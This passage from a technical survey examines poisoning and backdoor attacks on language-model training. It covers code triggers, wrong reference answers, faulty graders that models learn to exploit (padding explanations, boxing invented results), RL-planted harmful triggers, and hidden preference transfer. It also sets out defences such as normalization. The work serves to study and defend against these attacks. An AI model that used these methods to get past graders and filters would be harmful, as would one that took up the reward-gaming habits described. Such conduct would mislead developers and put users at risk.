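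They then tried enforcing a fixed style on all the code. For one model, the loop trigger worked 89.09% of the time without a defence. Converting the loops to a different `for` pattern cut this to 7.15%, but a rule meant to turn `for` loops into `while` loops only cut it to 88.95%. That rule should also have removed the trigger, so their tool may have skipped loops with empty brackets.

When the enforced style was the trigger itself, attack success rose to 99.23%. This is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, in which average attack success fell below 50% once 60% of the clean examples contained the trigger. If every example contains the trigger, the model can't use it to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. The increase therefore needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

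Attackers can also combine two patterns. One model learned a trigger made of the unusual loop and the form `i = i + 1`, which worked 79.59% of the time. The trigger worked 80.18% of the time with the loop alone and 21.85% with the increment alone, so a normalizer that fixed only the increments would not have weakened it.

Fixed rules cover only the patterns someone has thought of, so Ye and colleagues also asked ten language models to rewrite poisoned programs in a standard style. They used 100 examples for each type of attack and counted how often the rewriting destroyed the trigger.

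| Trigger | Least effective model | Average of ten models | Most effective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that never runs | 93% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Fixed ending added to names | 78% | 95.1% | 99% |
| Names tailored to each program | 92% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Rare equivalent code | 48.17% | 63.45% | 76.67% |

For the three older kinds of trigger, 23 of the 30 results were above 95%. For rare equivalent code, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had the highest rate and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion had the lowest. A higher rate means a better defence, so Ye and colleagues are mistaken when they call the Qwen model the most effective. Their counts don't show whether the rewritten programs still worked.

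These experiments normalized code that a model receives as input, whereas a grader's normalizer works on code that the model produces, so the percentages don't carry over to grading. But in both cases, a rule stops only the variations it covers, and a language model told to standardize code leaves many harmless-looking choices unchanged.

The results from normalizing inputs apply more directly to code in training prompts, such as the broken program in a repair task. Normalizing that code could remove a trigger before the model sees it. The developer would also need to normalize users' code after training, because a model that had already learned the trigger could still encounter it there. Some caution is still necessary because the models Ye and colleagues attacked had at most 3 billion parameters.

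Earlier defences tried to find the trigger instead of standardizing everything. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masked each name and statement in turn and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Many parts of clean code affected the prediction, but in poisoned code one part often had nearly all the influence, so CodePurify replaced that part with a substitute written by a second model. Masking a whole statement can lose some of the program's meaning. The method also seems less suited to a trigger spread over several ordinary lines, because it looks for a single suspicious name or statement.

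*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) still tests inserted triggers, including statements that never run, renamed variables, and longer ways of writing a constant, such as (4 + 6) × 2 for 20. The five steps above would remove a trigger in the name of a local variable, but not the other two. A developer would have to add steps that delete unreachable code and calculate constants.

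### Removing style before a judge reads the answer

A judge model can reward formatting even when the content is the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

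Two human annotators judged 30 of the pairs to check whether people find Markdown easier to read. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four most biased judges. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large.

Under GRPO, such a preference would make Markdown more common. It would also help an attacker who contributes completions, because planted text in a well-formatted answer would get part of the credit for the formatting. Both effects are inferences, since Soumik did not train any models.

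Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also recommends normalizing the format before judging but did not test it. For pairs like these, the effect is easy to predict. *SteerRM* (2026) defines a reward model's format bias as

Δ = R(Markdown version) − R(plain version)

where R is the reward for an answer. If a normalizer reduces both versions to the same plain text, R is the same and Δ is zero. Real answers seldom come in such pairs, and a model that plans to use headings may also organize its content differently. The normalizer would remove the headings but not the different organization.

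Developers can also correct the reward model itself. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model scored the version with bold text higher in 89.0% of pairs and the version with a list higher in 92.5%. Two retraining methods brought both figures close to 50%. Deleting the biased examples from the training data reduced the bias less and made the model considerably worse on a general test. Normalization avoids retraining, but the grader then can't reward formatting that helps, such as a table in an answer that compares ten products.

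In the format-tax study, Lee and colleagues checked whether markup had distorted their writing scores. They asked models to write in LaTeX and had GPT-5.2 score each text twice, once as written and once with the markup removed. They report that the scores "did not meaningfully change", so the LaTeX requirement had made the writing itself worse.

Writing in LaTeX lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 13.7 points. Removing the markup before grading reduced the loss to 10.1 points, so the markup accounted for about a quarter of the original loss. For the other models, removing it changed the score by at most 1.2 points when they wrote directly in LaTeX without a hidden scratchpad. A developer can't assume that a judge is biased towards or against markup, but can easily test for bias by scoring a sample with and without it.

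### Rewriting the wording as well

Removing markup leaves the wording unchanged, and wording can also affect a judge's decision. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, before and after another model rewrote both answers in the same style. With a humorous style, the bias fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and from 2.0% to 1.2% for a 72-billion-parameter one. With a style described as attractive, it fell to 7.2% and 1.4%, respectively. More than half of the bias remained in all four cases.

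The style used for normalization can affect how much a judge favours its own answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing some words with synonyms reduced this self-preference, but having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, increased it. The researchers had expected a further reduction. They attribute the increase to the judge relying more on whether it agreed with the content once the styles matched.

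Style also explains little of judges' error in grading mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) rewrote 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, putting them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The judge still made a large error on 88.9% of them. Normalizing the format will therefore probably not help a judge catch a planted false step that would otherwise fool it.

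A language model that rewrites an answer can also change its meaning. It might turn "this may fail" into "this fails", or correct a mistake that should have lost marks. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) sets out a way to measure this for decisions about complaints. The researchers make one version of each complaint stronger and another weaker, then compare the gap between the resulting decisions with and without rewriting:

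retention = gap after rewriting / gap without rewriting

If the two versions differ by 2 points without rewriting and by 1.5 points with it, retention is 75%, so rewriting has removed a quarter of a difference that should affect the grade. A developer could test a code normalizer similarly, by changing `<` to `<=` in a set of programs and checking that each changed program still differs from its original after normalization.

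### When different answers become the same

A normalizer that discards too much can give an attacker extra freedom. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) counts how often models gave the same short answer, using a normalizer that keeps only the last word of each reply. It reduces "A common color is blue" to "blue", as the count requires. A grader using the same rule would also accept "Anything except blue" as "blue". The rule rejects only replies of more than fifteen words, so the grader would ignore up to fourteen words before the answer.

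Removing markup can cause similar errors. In Markdown, asterisks around text make it italic, so a program that strips the notation would turn the answer 2\*3\*4, which equals 24, into 234.

The code normalizer in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* has a weaker fallback for programs that it can't parse. It removes comments, condenses white space and converts everything to lower case, then measures the overlap between the two programs' tokens. Converting to lower case merges the variables N and n, which programmers often use for different things. Condensing white space can hide whether a Python statement is inside a loop. The overlap doesn't depend on token order, so "price - discount" and "discount - price" match perfectly.

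These errors do limited harm in the original system, because a program that Python can't parse won't run anyway. They would matter more if a developer used the fallback for a language without a suitable parser. An attacker could also deliberately write code that makes the parser fail, to reach the weaker check. Rejecting anything the main normalizer can't parse prevents this, but honest models then lose their reward whenever they use a valid language feature that the parser doesn't support.

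### Two programs, two readings

Even a careful normalizer fails if another program reads the same output differently. Python's standard JSON reader accepts `{"answer": 7, "answer": 19}` and keeps the last value, while some other readers keep the first. If the right answer is 19, a grader using Python's reader gives full reward, but a user's program may act on 7.

Lenient parsers create more opportunities of this kind. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses one to read the verdicts of a judge model. The parser removes code-block markers, takes the first passage in curly brackets and translates alternative field names, so that "classification" becomes "label". This lets it read verdicts with small formatting mistakes. In training, however, a completion could contain its own passage in curly brackets with a favourable label. If the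 judge quoted that passage before giving its verdict, the parser would take the quotation as the verdict. The study did not test this attack. A strict parser that accepts only a single JSON object would prevent it.

Code has the same problem. Some East Asian fonts use full-width letters, which Python treats as ordinary letters when they appear in a name. A filter that searches the text for the function name `eval` would miss a full-width spelling, but Python would still run the function. A normalizer that uses Python's own parser converts the name to its ordinary spelling.

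Readers can disagree about an output even without an attacker. *RLAR* (2026) describes three training runs that used learned reward models. The instructions specified a row of four hash signs before each answer in one set of maths problems and a LaTeX box around each answer in another. The trained models put every answer in a box, which the reward models had accepted, but all three scored 0.00 on the first set because the final test could not read that format.

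As with network traffic, it is safest to give the same normalized text to every program that reads the answer. In the first example, the developer would parse the JSON once, rewrite it with a single answer field, and send that version to both the grader and the user.

### A hijacked formatting package

The normalizer is software, so someone could tamper with it. On 18 July 2025, two months before the attack on chalk and debug, attackers published malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier. This package helps developers use the JavaScript formatter Prettier with ESLint, a program that checks code for mistakes. The attack did not affect Prettier itself.

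Gooding (2025) reported in *Active Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers stole the maintainer's access token using a website with a name similar to npm's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular npm Package Compromised in Phishing Attack*, the malicious versions were online for less than two hours, but the package had 36 million downloads a week. The entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2025-54313*, links to a government catalogue of weaknesses that attackers are known to have exploited.

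The malware ran from an installation script, so it could infect developers who never formatted anything. The script worked only on Windows, according to JFrog's *eslint-config-prettier Hijack* (2025), so a training server running Linux would have escaped this attack. JFrog also reports that the attackers hijacked several other packages by the same maintainer. Early reports listed four malicious versions of eslint-config-prettier, but JFrog found that one of them, 10.1.6, was safe.

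A hijacked formatter could do more damage in a training pipeline, though these reports describe no such case. The formatter reads every completion and writes the text that the grader scores. It could repair failing programs that contain an attacker's phrase, so that they receive full reward. If its output also becomes training text, the formatter could insert the phrase too.

Pinned versions and hashes reduce this risk, and the formatter can run without network access. A developer can also use a separate program to compare the syntax trees before and after formatting, which would expose any change to the code. Black makes this comparison by default, but a hijacked copy could skip it. Syntax trees leave out comments, so the comparison would miss any that the formatter added. The developer should therefore strip comments after formatting, not before.

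## Which poisons pass through all of these constraints?

Required formats, small edits, allowlists and normalization restrict the form of an output, but they don't establish that its content is right or limit how a trained model responds to untested prompts. A poison can therefore pass through all of them by making a wrong answer count as right, by staying inactive until a trigger appears, or by slightly biasing thousands of permitted choices. The evidence on triggers and biased choices comes mainly from deliberate attacks. The evidence on wrong answers being accepted comes from studies of grading errors without an attacker, so applying it to poisoning is an inference.

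### Wrong reference answers

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 19, and an attacker has changed the reference answer to 21. A model that writes 21 in the required format gets full reward, and one that writes 19 gets none. A normalizer would only make the wrong answer match more reliably, by turning "21.0" into "21". In the formal model, the reward V(x, c) depends on the canonical form c, and the attacker has changed V.

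A wrong reference can teach its answer only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If the model writes 21 in 1% of its attempts, a group of sixteen completions has a 15% chance of including at least one 21. If exactly one completion in the group does so, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, so training makes that answer much more common. If the model never writes 21, it learns nothing from the prompt. An attacker would therefore do best to choose mistakes that the model already makes.

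A small set of possible answers makes this easier. Multiple choice leaves almost no room for a hidden message in the answer, but a model that guesses will often pick the attacker's wrong letter.

Zhu and Kang measured the damage from wrong references in maths training that already required a boxed answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong references in these tests were mistakes a model had made, so they were plausible.

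Training on wrong answers also reduced the number of problems the model could solve when it had several tries at each, whereas training on clean data increased it. Zhu and Kang found that the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1% below the untrained one. Its responses were also 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than those of the model trained on clean data.

A loss of 1.5 points is small enough to overlook, and an attacker would probably need far fewer than 10% of the references to be wrong. Wrong references on a single topic might do serious harm there while barely changing the average, though Zhu and Kang did not test this. One method that corrects the training signal for a known error rate failed on these wrong answers even when the researchers gave it the true error rates. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

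### Graders that accept wrong answers

Random grading errors do relatively little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming exercises with varying amounts of random error in the rewards. With error rates of up to 20%, the final validation reward stayed within one percentage point of the result without errors, and at 30% it stayed within about two. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

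An attacker would choose errors that follow a pattern, because a model can learn to exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) built such errors into a grader for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models had to put the answer in a box. With a correct grader, their accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

One faulty grader also accepted wrong numbers within a certain margin of the right one. By about step 50, almost all of the models' wrong answers fell within this margin. Nearly all completions then received the same reward, so training stalled at a lower accuracy.

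The researchers then halved the margin by accepting errors on only one side of the right answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong numbers, but the results were worse, especially for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a grader is safe. A one-sided margin probably teaches the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

These errors are in the value of the boxed number. The required format, in place throughout, did not prevent them, and a normalizer would have had nothing to remove.

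Errors linked to a word are easier to block. In the run where the word "python" earned full reward, the model did not simply add the word to its usual answer. It wrote code that it had no means of running and then boxed an invented result. Egashira and colleagues explain such outcomes with what they call the conditional advantage of a feature t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all completions y that contain t

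Here A* is the advantage that a correct grader would give. A positive C(t) means that completions with the feature tend to be better than average. The researchers tested many three-token phrases as the feature that earned full reward. Among common phrases, those with a negative C(t) made accuracy collapse, while those with a positive C(t) usually held it at a lower level. Rare phrases with a negative C(t) became rarer and did no damage.

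An attacker who tampers with the grader therefore needs a feature that the model already produces fairly often. A constraint that keeps this feature out of the output, or just out of the grader's input, would prevent the model from discovering the fault. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which a judge model sometimes accepted empty answers. Five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, and the models in them mostly wrote nothing. A rule requiring an integer would have rejected the empty answers.

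Earlier training can also supply the feature. In another study in the survey, models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by exploiting the tests. Two of the six models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. This supports the earlier inference that someone could plant a preference before reinforcement learning and let that training amplify it.

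A grader can also steer a model by rejecting correct answers. Egashira and colleagues trained two models with a grader that gave no reward to any response in English. One, a Qwen model, learned to answer in Chinese, and the other filled its responses with repeated English words, which the language detector failed to classify as English. Both models still learned to do the sums. An attacker could use such a grader to teach a habit without accepting any wrong answers. This attack would fail if the grader received only the boxed number.

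### Errors within a very narrow format

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a constructed task to show that a narrow output helps little when the check is incomplete. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward.

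The researchers first trained a 500-million-parameter model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They designed the task to produce this failure, so we can't use these rates to predict what would happen elsewhere. But the experiment shows that wrong answers can consist entirely of permitted digits.

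*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with explanations. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of an access-control policy. Each decision was either "allow" or "block" and depended on up to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A program could calculate exactly which features had determined each decision, so the researchers could score every explanation correctly while training the models with a worse grader.

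A grader that checked only the decision word did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. It scored the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half. In training, the model soon got full reward for every completion, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal.

Another grader checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowered the grader's score, so the model padded its explanations. In one case, it cited eight features when three were enough. The grader's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the experiments were repeated, the effect went in the same direction in all ten comparisons, but its size varied.

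The model took its padding from a fixed set of ten features, so an allowlist of those features would not have stopped the padding. A penalty for citing too many features might have, just as a size penalty discourages unnecessary code.

In the same study, leaving out a single rule of the policy changed the decision in 10.1% of the 124,416 possible situations. An attacker who deleted that rule from the grader would make it reward many wrong decisions, each expressed as one permitted word.

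Graders for code have comparable gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an attacker, allowed repeated attempts, passed the tests with a patch known to be wrong on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. But not every gap does harm in training. In another study, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by 0.20 points, and the model did not produce more of the wrongly accepted programs as training continued.

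### Why the reward hides the damage

Moya and colleagues explain how the reward can rise while the answers get worse. Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the share of correct answers is

p × (1 − q)

Suppose that p rises from 60% to 90% during training, while q rises from 50% to 80%. The reward improves by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 18%. In general, correctness falls whenever

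p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′

where p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change. The left side is what the model loses as wrong answers replace right ones among those accepted. The right side is what it gains from having more answers accepted.

They also derived what makes q grow. Let s_H be the average direction in which the parameters must move to make wrong but accepted answers more likely. Let s_G be the same for right answers and s_N for rejected ones. Then q rises if

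(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to write right answers instead of rejected ones also favours the wrong but accepted answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so wrong answers can reinforce themselves. In small simulated decision problems, correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. With 30% wrong, it improved at first and then declined, and with 50% it declined throughout.

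No monitor can find these errors from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, completions, rewards and everything calculated from them. Training uses the grader's verdict, not the truth, so the record would be the same if every accepted answer were right. Likewise, a normalizer or format rule can't determine whether 19 or 21 is correct unless someone has built in that information.

Checking a sample of accepted answers can provide such information. Moya and colleagues used such checks to correct the training updates. Accuracy on their digit task reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

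Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty grader and a correct one. Where accuracy had stalled, using the correct grader once every ten steps was mostly enough for it to recover. Where accuracy had collapsed, they had to use the correct grader every second step. In most cases, the models kept the habit that the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer who saw accuracy recover could therefore still have a model with a planted habit.

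### Behaviour behind a trigger

Guo and colleagues' attack is the most direct evidence of a triggered behaviour surviving a correct grader. They added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in maths, science or programming. Each poisoned prompt combined a solvable problem with a harmful request, so that a completion normally earned the reward only if it also complied with the request.

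Before training on the mixed data, the five models tested gave harmful responses to between 9.0% and 24.6% of triggered requests. After training, they did so for between 60.5% and 76.3%. The average rose from about 14% to 69%, a little less than the 73% in the abstract. Without the trigger, the models' safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of those of models trained on clean data.

A required answer format doesn't stop this attack if the harmful text can appear in the reasoning, and an allowlist of packages doesn't restrict ordinary prose. Normalizing before grading doesn't help either, because the trainer still reinforces the raw text. These are inferences; Guo and colleagues did not test any of the constraints.

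Even an answer-only format can contain a triggered error. Suppose a model may answer only "allow" or "block". An attacker could add prompts that contain a particular phrase and always have "allow" as the reference answer, even when "block" is correct. The model might then learn to answer correctly unless the phrase appears. Similarly, requiring unique ciphertexts doesn't stop a replaced encryption program that misbehaves only on a rare input.

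Guo and colleagues did test four defences, which lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10% on average. For comparison, they also planted a backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. Two of the defences reduced that backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5%, but the backdoor planted through reinforcement learning still succeeded 57.0% and 61.0% of the time against the same two defences.

Longer reasoning did not help either. In a small reasoning model, the attack succeeded in 83.0% of responses with fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning and in 87.0% of those with more than 1,500. The harmful text tended to come late in the response, after a long stretch of legitimate reasoning.

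The attack's trigger consists of lengthy instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit are easier to detect than a short phrase. A developer might remove the trigger by normalizing all training prompts into a fixed form. The four constraints would not do this, because they apply to what the model writes.

### Signals spread over many samples

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a model trained on strings of numbers written by another model picked up that model's liking for owls, though the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) explains that this probably happened because both models came from the same base model. The effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model learned from the output of GPT-4o.

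An output restricted to numbers can still carry a lot of information if many numbers are acceptable. A list of ten three-digit numbers has about 10^30 possible versions, so it can carry roughly 100 bits. An integer answer to a maths problem can carry much less, because the grader accepts only one value.

Draganov and colleagues found a way to transfer such preferences between unrelated models. They told one model to answer concisely and to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer 52,000 general questions. Then they deleted every answer with a visible link to the target, using about 100 search patterns per target and a judge model that rated each answer three times. The remaining answers looked harmless. One converted 15 degrees Celsius to "59°", and another explained an API as "A software intermediary".

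Other models that trained on these answers developed the preference anyway. The researchers measured it by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country, religion or similar, and counting how often it named the target. A broader measure also accepted closely related answers, such as Christianity instead of Catholicism. Models that trained on clean answers scored close to zero.

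Filtering hardly helped. A judge model given an exact description of how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The same method caught every example of several other kinds of poison in tests, including a strange trigger word, so the filter was not especially weak. A classifier trained on actual poisoned answers stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

Paraphrasing was the most effective defence overall. Another model rewrote every answer, turning "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." into "Bags of ice. Trash bags. Extension cords." The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini. For the figures without paraphrasing, the researchers removed 10% of the answers from the data at random.

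| Target | Named the target, without paraphrasing | Named the target, with paraphrasing | Broader measure, without paraphrasing | Broader measure, with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 32% | 82% | 52% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 24% | 64% | 34% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 22% | 63% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 52% | 52% | 40% |

On the stricter measure, paraphrasing cut the first three rates by more than half, so Draganov and colleagues understate those results when they call the reductions marginal. The United Kingdom's rate rose from 18 to 26 mentions in 50 questions, which could be due to chance. On the broader measure, all four rates fell by less than half.

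The larger GPT-4.1 showed smaller reductions for most targets. Paraphrasing lowered the stricter measure from 64% to 44% for Catholicism, from 80% to 60% for Reagan, and from 50% to 44% for the United Kingdom. Only the preference for Stalin nearly disappeared, falling from 33% to 8%.

Of the defences in this study, paraphrasing is the closest to normalizing training text, but it doesn't produce a canonical form. It replaces one free choice of words with another, and the new wording may preserve part of the signal. Draganov and colleagues did not test a stricter normalizer, which might remove more of the signal, for example by always using the same term for "bin liners" and "trash bags".

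### Prompts with many valid answers

The most important result for narrowing concerns the questions rather than the answers. Draganov and colleagues had a model rate each prompt by how many different good answers it allowed, so a request for a story would rate higher than an arithmetic question. They then trained a Gemma 3 model on poisoned answers that favoured Catholicism.

The trained model named Catholicism more than 50% of the time with 5,000 prompts from the most open-ended group, but less than 20% of the time with 5,000 from the middle group. This agrees with the formal model, in which a prompt with more acceptable outputs leaves more room for a message.

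The researchers tested the narrowest prompts only in combination with open-ended ones. Poisoned answers to the narrow prompts made the attack significantly stronger than clean answers to the same prompts did, so even short factual answers seem to carry some of the signal. A short answer can still be written as "59°", "59" or "59 degrees", and these small differences add up over thousands of answers.

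This experiment covered one target and one model. It also selected prompts instead of restricting the answers to a given prompt, so it supports narrowing only indirectly. A required format might reduce the signal in a similar way, but none of these studies measured that.

The effect's strength depended on the share of poisoned answers. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this kind of poison. But it did not weaken Guo and colleagues' triggered attack, in which the same 200 prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes.

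All of the *Phantom Transfer* experiments used supervised training, and Draganov and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the things they did not test. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own completions, so no other model can pass on a preference through them. The risk returns if outsiders contribute completions, as in decentralised GRPO, or if developers first train the model on another model's answers.

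### What each constraint does to each poison

None of the studies used for the following table tested any of the four constraints by training in a deliberately poisoned reinforcement learning environment with and without it. Gupta and Joshi's ten groups of remedies for grader errors do not include any of the four constraints.

"Measured" means an experiment included both the constraint (or something close to it) and the poison (or an equivalent error). All other entries are inferences. "Normalization" means normalizing before grading unless the entry mentions the training text.

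| Where the poison sits | Required answer format | Minimal edits | Allowlist | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | Leaves untouched (measured) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) |
| Grader that accepts wrong values | Leaves untouched (measured) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) |
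| Grader that rewards a word or layout | Blocks if the grader receives only the answer (inferred) | Weakens if the feature makes the edit larger (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Blocks whatever it removes (inferred) |
| Trigger in the training prompts | Leaves untouched if free text is allowed (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) |
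| Text or code planted in outside completions | Leaves untouched in the reasoning field (measured) | Weakens for added code (inferred) | Blocks unlisted packages only (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) |
| Signal spread over many outside completions | Weakens (inferred) | Weakens for code (inferred) | Weakens for the choice of package (inferred) | Weakens if it rewrites the training text (measured for paraphrasing in supervised training) |
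| Harmful change within a small edit | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched unless it bans the operation (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) |
| Listed package that turns malicious | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) | Leaves untouched unless versions are pinned (inferred) | Leaves untouched (inferred) |

The measured entry for outside completions comes from the decentralised experiments of Blagoev and colleagues. Like the boxed-sum experiments, these had no matching run without the required format, so they show that the poisons can succeed despite the format, but not whether it weakened them.
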